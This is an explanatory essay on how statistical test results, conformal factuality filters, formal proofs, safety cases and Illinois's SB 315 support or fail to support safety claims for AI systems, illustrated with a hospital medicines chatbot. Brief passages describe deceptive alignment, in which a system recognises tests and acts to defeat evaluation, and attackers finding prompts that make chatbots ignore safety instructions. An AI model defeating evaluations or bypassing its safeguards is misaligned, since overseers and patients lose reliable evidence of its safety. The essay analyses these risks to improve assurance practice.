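An assurance claim is a statement to a buyer, a regulator or the public, backed by evidence, that a system is safe, fair or private to some degree. Suppose a company wants to tell hospitals that its chatbot, which answers questions about medicines, almost never recommends a dangerous dose. The company runs 3,000 test conversations, reviewers find no dangerous dose in any of them, and a statistics library turns this result into an upper limit on the failure rate. The company's argument has four steps.

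1. The library reports that the failure rate is below a certain level.
2. The conditions behind that level hold when hospitals use the chatbot.
3. The reviewers counted the same harm that hospitals care about.
4. Therefore harm is rare.

The library supplies only the first step. The company has to establish the next two from what it knows about hospitals, patients and its own tests.

### No failures in 3,000 tests

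If the chatbot fails in a share p of conversations, and the tests are independent, the chance of 3,000 clean tests is (1 − p)^3,000. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.0998 per cent. The company can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of tests is a quick way to get about the same answer.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that the expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. With a million conversations a day, even the clean test's limit of 0.1 per cent is compatible with up to about 1,000 dangerous doses daily. The real number may be far lower, but 3,000 tests are too few to show that.

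| True failure rate | Chance of 3,000 clean tests | Failures per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 99.7% | 1 |

To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the company would need about three million tests without a failure. Automatic checking makes testing on that scale possible for some tasks. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimated how often language models fail on maths problems built from templates, in which the names, places and numbers vary. On three of the templates, the estimates for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, ranged from 0.2 to 4.4 failures per thousand. Where no failures occurred, the paper reported an upper limit of 5.3 per million. A program can check a maths answer by comparing it with the right one, but recognising a dangerous dose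 usually takes a pharmacist, and few companies could pay pharmacists to read three million conversations.

People also tend to infer more from a clean record than it supports. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driverless car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver, and concludes that the failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. A car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37 per cent chance of such a record. At 95 per cent confidence, the record supports an upper limit of three failures per million miles.

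*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the exact binomial method to harmful outputs and notes that its limits hold only at the confidence level the user chose. A company that publishes twenty limits at 95 per cent confidence, one for each kind of harm, should be prepared for one of them to be wrong.

### How the limit stops applying

The calculation assumes 3,000 independent conversations drawn from the same source as the hospitals' real ones. To save effort, testers often write 300 questions and ask each one ten times, which breaks this assumption. As with related questions on a benchmark, the company may then learn little more than it would from 300 tests, and the limit could be as high as 1 per cent. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) also warns that a language model's responses are not always independent.

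A change of users can weaken the evidence just as much. Suppose 60 of the 3,000 test conversations were about doses for children. If a children's hospital then adopts the chatbot, only those 60 are directly relevant, and 60 tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to almost 5 per cent. The company may still quote 0.1 per cent because the software has not changed.

An average failure rate can hide concentrated failures. In the maths problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, names and places made little difference, but failures clustered at a few values of certain numbers. A user whose question contains one of those values faces a much higher failure rate than the average. For a medicines chatbot, the equivalent might be an unusual body weight or a drug with two common strengths.

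Random testing measures how often ordinary users run into a failure, but it gives little evidence of how hard it is to cause one deliberately. If one prompt in 10,000 makes a chatbot ignore its safety instructions, 3,000 random tests have about a three in four chance of missing the problem. An attacker can search for such a prompt, then reuse it and post it online. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release.

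The company's own repairs can also invalidate the limit. Suppose the first round of tests finds five dangerous doses. The engineers correct the chatbot on those five questions, run the same 3,000 again and find no dangerous doses. This result doesn't establish the 0.1 per cent limit, because they have fitted the chatbot to the test. A conformal threshold fails for the same reason when the developer has trained the model on the calibration data. The engineers need fresh questions after the repairs and again whenever the model changes, which may happen without the company's involvement if it rents the model from another firm.

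The hardest case is a system that behaves differently when it is being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss deceptive alignment, in which an AI system recognises features that occur only in tests and acts to defeat the evaluation. More tests of the same kind would not help, since they would all have those features. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by using real conversations, but they cannot calculate from the results whether this has worked. The company needs other evidence on this point, such as monitoring after release or an examination of the model's internal workings.

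### What the test counted

Even a sound limit on a failure rate applies only to the kind of failure the testers counted. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference*, the comparison between models depended on the definition of failure. The broader definitions also counted cases such as gibberish or the lack of a refusal, which some models produced more often than others. A buyer who saw only the failure rates could pick a different model depending on the seller's definition.

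Reviewers also make mistakes. If they catch only 80 per cent of dangerous doses, 3,000 conversations with nothing flagged put the true rate below 0.125 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, which is a small difference. But if they never recognise one type of danger, such as an interaction with a herbal remedy, the test provides no limit on how often that type occurs, however many conversations they read. The same is true of an AI model that checks the chatbot's answers, and such a model may well fail to recognise the same dangers as the chatbot.

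Another limitation is that the company's figure covers dangerous doses in the chatbot's text, while hospitals want to know about harm to patients. A dangerous dose harms nobody if a nurse notices it, and an answer without one can still do harm, for example by persuading someone with a serious infection to put off treatment until Monday.

### Filters for false statements

Several research groups have built tools that attach a statistical confidence level to a language model's output. Many use conformal prediction, and a common approach is to delete doubtful statements until the rest meet a target.

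*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes the basic method, which Mohri and Hashimoto published in 2024. For the medicines chatbot, with a 90 per cent target, the method would work as follows.

1. The company collects 100 questions and the chatbot's answers. It splits each answer into separate claims, such as "ibuprofen can irritate the stomach".
2. A scoring function gives every claim a confidence between 0 and 1.
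3. Reviewers mark each claim as true or false. For each answer, the company finds the lowest cut-off that would remove every false claim. If the highest-scoring false claim has a confidence of 0.80, the cut-off has to be just above 0.80.
4. The company sorts the 100 cut-offs from low to high and takes the 91st, by the same ranking argument as in ordinary conformal prediction. Suppose it is 0.85.
5. When a hospital asks a new question, the software deletes every claim with a confidence below 0.85 and shows the rest.

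The chance that the shortened answer contains no false claim is then at least 90 per cent, averaged over questions and calibration sets. This guarantee again requires the 100 questions and the new one to be exchangeable. *Conformal Policy Control* also mentions an extension by Cherian and colleagues, intended to make the guarantee hold within subgroups of prompts.

This guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the filtered answers become less useful. If ten of the 100 calibration answers contain a false claim with a confidence of 0.99, the cut-off rises to at least 0.99 and the filter deletes nearly everything. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) accordingly treats the choice of scoring function as critical to the method's performance.

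A filter that deletes every answer would satisfy the guarantee, because an empty answer contains no false claims. Deleting only part of an answer can be worse than deleting all of it. If the chatbot writes "take two tablets every six hours" with high confidence and "do not take this with blood thinners" with less, the filter might keep the first sentence and delete the second. The answer would then contain nothing false but be more dangerous than before. A company that needs answers to be both true and complete would have to guarantee both. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) addresses a related problem by applying conformal methods to the importance of what a summary keeps.

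The word "factual" has a narrow meaning in this work. According to *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), Mohri and Hashimoto count a claim as factual if it follows from a reference text they treat as true. If the reference is an old leaflet, the filter will keep advice that has since turned out to be wrong. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), a claim counts as correct if its score for support from the reference passes a fixed threshold. Another AI model can do the scoring, in which case the guarantee applies to that model's scores. If the model wrongly approves false claims in 5 answers out of 100, a nominal 90 per cent guarantee may really be 85 per cent.

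Deleting statements one by one also causes problems in reasoning, because later steps depend on earlier ones. If a dose calculation has four steps and the filter removes the second, the final figure may be correct but nobody can check it. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* describes a remedy called coherent factuality, which keeps a claim only together with the claims that support it. This assumes that someone knows the true logical links between the claims, which may not be the case in practice. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead steers the model towards answers with high confidence scores while it writes. The paper reports more useful answers than filtering gives at the same target level, especially where claims depend heavily on each other.

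### Different promises at the same percentage

Other tools promise something weaker or simply different, and a product page could describe all of them as "90 per cent reliable".

Conformal risk control limits an average amount of error. *IntroConformal* (2026) applies it to models that describe images, limiting the expected share of unsupported claims among those the software keeps. The share counts as zero if no claims are left. With a limit of 10 per cent, every description could contain an error, such as one false claim in ten, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto's filter at 90 per cent allows errors in only one answer out of ten. The rule for empty descriptions weakens the guarantee further. If the software deletes every claim in half of the descriptions, 20 per cent of the claims in each of the others can be false and the average is still 10 per cent.

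*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) aims to produce a set of answers that contains at least one correct answer. Such a set would be useful to a programmer who can test ten candidate solutions, but not to a patient given ten suggested doses, nine of them wrong.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling* describes a guardrail that estimates how risky a prompt is before the model answers it. The method predicts how many responses the model can generate for the prompt before the first unsafe one, and gives a calibrated lower bound on that number. Sampling a few responses can easily miss the risk, because an unsafe response may occur once in a million tries, and someone who samples ten then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing one. A prompt with a low bound needs stricter checks, and a company could also use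 the bound to limit how many responses a user may request. The bound holds at a chosen rate across prompts in general, so at 90 per cent it may be too optimistic for one prompt in ten. Prompts written to cause harm could easily make up most of those.

A non-specialist who installs one of these tools gets a percentage and a short description. Someone writing a sales brochure from these could easily confuse "90 per cent of answers contain no false claim" with "10 per cent of claims are false on average".

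### Guarantees from a model of the world

Some researchers think testing will never be enough for powerful AI and developers should have to prove safety. Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, call their version guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a safety specification that defines acceptable outcomes mathematically, a world model that describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification according to that model. The verifier can produce a complete proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

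An insulin pump controlled by AI would be a good candidate for a safety proof. The specification might be that the patient's blood sugar never falls below a certain level, and the world model would be equations for how the body responds to insulin and food. The verifier would then have to show that no sequence of doses the controller can give would take blood sugar below that level. Such a proof has a great advantage over 3,000 clean trials because it covers situations that nobody tested.

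The proof is about the equations, but the patient may differ from them. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps supports real-world safety with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.1 per cent, this lower bound is 90 per cent after 100 steps but only 37 per cent after 1,000, which is about three and a half days if the pump acts every five minutes.

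The strongest claims go beyond probabilities. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that defending against a superintelligent adversary requires making harm impossible under the laws of physics, because no amount of intelligence can break those laws.

Critics focus on the gap between the model and the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers proved that certain kinds of bug could not make the software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. If so, perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50 per cent to about 40. Dickson expects similar limits for proofs about AI, because the most serious threats involve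 human bodies, minds and societies that nobody can model precisely.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds says formal verification only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time listing what could go wrong and why. He also notes that even a small language model is far too large for current verification tools, and that a proof which treats floating-point numbers as real numbers is irrelevant to the actual program. Rounding has already broken privacy guarantees and robustness certificates in much simpler software.

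Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She mainly argues that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof based on that limit holds for any temperature below it. If engineers make every such limit wide enough, the model covers everything the real system can do. A monitor can then check the system's behaviour against the model's limits and switch to a simple backup controller if the behaviour goes outside them.

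This answers the objection for the insulin pump, where doctors know roughly how fast blood sugar can fall, but it doesn't carry over easily to a chatbot. One commenter on Ammann's reply asks how anyone would construct such limits for human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. The limits would have to allow for nearly any reaction to nearly any sentence, so the verifier could approve almost nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the related difficulty of defining "harmful" advice, which depends on countless facts about the world and involves cases where people disagree.

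Another commenter on the same post considers monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That seems mistaken, because a guarantee that depends on a model of the world is worth little unless somebody checks that the model still fits. Most of the statistical libraries described so far have no such check.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy once the cases become complex enough. A developer can still use such a verifier by rejecting anything it doesn't certify, but some safe systems will then never be approved.

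*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, states that quantitative and formal techniques could not yet give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave, though it recommends further work. The main public programme in the area, Safeguarded AI, has since scaled back its aims for frontier AI. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, set it up in 2024, partly to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary AI models were improving so fast that the programme no longer needed to train specialised ones. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA moved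 £18 million into tools for mathematical proof, and the programme now aims first at cybersecurity and then at physical systems such as power grids and medical devices.

Neither reason is an admission that the critics are right about world models. But their point is weakest for the new targets, because a program's code determines its behaviour to a greater degree than a chatbot's advice determines a patient's. In an earlier American programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard.

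### Safety cases

Engineers in the nuclear, aviation and car industries have long dealt with evidence that no single figure can sum up. They write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The limit of 0.1 per cent would be one piece of evidence in the medicines chatbot's safety case. The case would also need separate arguments that the test questions resemble real ones, that reviewers recognise dangerous doses, and that nurses catch some of the remaining errors.

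This makes the weak points visible and shows how quickly doubts accumulate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small part of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each component. The simplest calculation adds the doubts, so seven doubts of 0.7 per cent make 4.9 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence in each component, the total doubt would be 35 per cent.

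A complete safety case might have 100 components, and each would then need 99.95 per cent confidence. Nobody can honestly claim that much confidence in a judgement like "the test questions resemble real ones". Barrett and colleagues think the required levels would be very difficult to reach, particularly where the argument depends on predictions. They point out that independent arguments for the same claim would help. If two arguments each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong only 1 per cent of the time. If both depend on the same test questions, the second adds much less confidence.

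The same uncertainty affects products that combine several safeguards. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) uses the invented example of a caregiver robot whose three layers meet their guarantees 95, 90 and 92 per cent of the time. If the designers don't know how the failures are related, they can be sure only that all three guarantees hold at least 77 per cent of the time. The paper raises this figure to 83 per cent by accounting for how often pairs of layers fail together. The correct figure is 82.6 per cent, because the paper's numbers also include a 0.4 per cent chance that all three layers fail at once. A developer who installs three libraries with separately reported levels faces the same problem, because none of the libraries includes information about the other two.

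Barrett and colleagues also had several language models act as experts and estimate the probabilities in the argument. Other people can repeat this procedure, which makes it better than one engineer's private opinion. But if the models have a blind spot, repeating the procedure may just reproduce the same error. The paper's recommendation to have outsiders attack the safety case seems more valuable.

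*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a broader complaint from safety engineering, that safety cases for advanced AI mostly argue that a finished system is safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it. The paper says an aircraft is safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only one step. By this standard, 3,000 clean conversations are weak evidence unless the company can also explain why its chatbot should be safe. AI developers could reply that they have to rely more on tests because they can't yet predict a model's behaviour from its training as an engineer predicts the strength of a wing. That is true, but it is a reason for less confidence in the product and doesn't make the tests more informative.

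Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that a manager may approve a long, coherent safety argument, perhaps written by an AI model, without understanding it. Their example is a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that operate near people. If such a company wanted to claim that the chance of harm would stay below 1 in 10,000 over three months, it would need about 30,000 independent three-month trials without harm to support the claim by testing alone at 95 per cent confidence. Most of the support would therefore have to come from argument.

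The researchers propose that the decision-maker write a personal statement of what they understand and what they don't, and pass tests of their ability to explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. The safety case should also list its simplifications, such as "The 3,000 tests are independent", and justify each one as close enough to the truth for this decision. The researchers designed the tests of understanding but haven't yet given them to anyone. They also found that companies building on a frontier model would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which frontier developers don't currently supply.

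### What the law asks for

Recent laws in California and New York and parts of the European Union's AI Act generally require developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also requires independent verification. DLA Piper (2026) considers the three state laws otherwise very similar.

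The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) puts its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. From January 2028, they must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must receive the unredacted documents and report on its methods and the company's internal controls. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Violations can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

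The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements, including its duty to follow its own framework. The auditor doesn't assess whether the system is safe. Suppose a company commits in its framework to running 3,000 test conversations before each release, then runs them and publishes the result. The auditor can confirm all this even if the conversations look nothing like real use. The law sets no maximum failure rate or confidence level. It requires the company to summarize each risk assessment and its results, but not to state the conditions under which a reported figure holds. The closest requirement is to publish a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them.

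The ban on misleading statements could be more useful. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a failure rate published without its conditions might be one. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An engineer who took the figure from a respected library without knowing the conditions attached to the figure would have a plausible defence.

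In established industries, technical standards such as ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft software specify how much evidence a given level of risk requires. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI in early 2025, and no common guidelines for assessing confidence in a safety case. Each developer therefore decides how much evidence is enough.

The medicines chatbot would fall outside the Illinois law. The law limits "catastrophic risk" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and only through weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight, or escape from control. A thousand dangerous doses a day, each given to a different patient, don't meet that definition. A small company that builds its product on someone else's model also has none of the duties that apply to large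 developers. It can install a conformal filter and advertise the percentage without stating the conditions under which it holds, so a hospital would have to ask for them.
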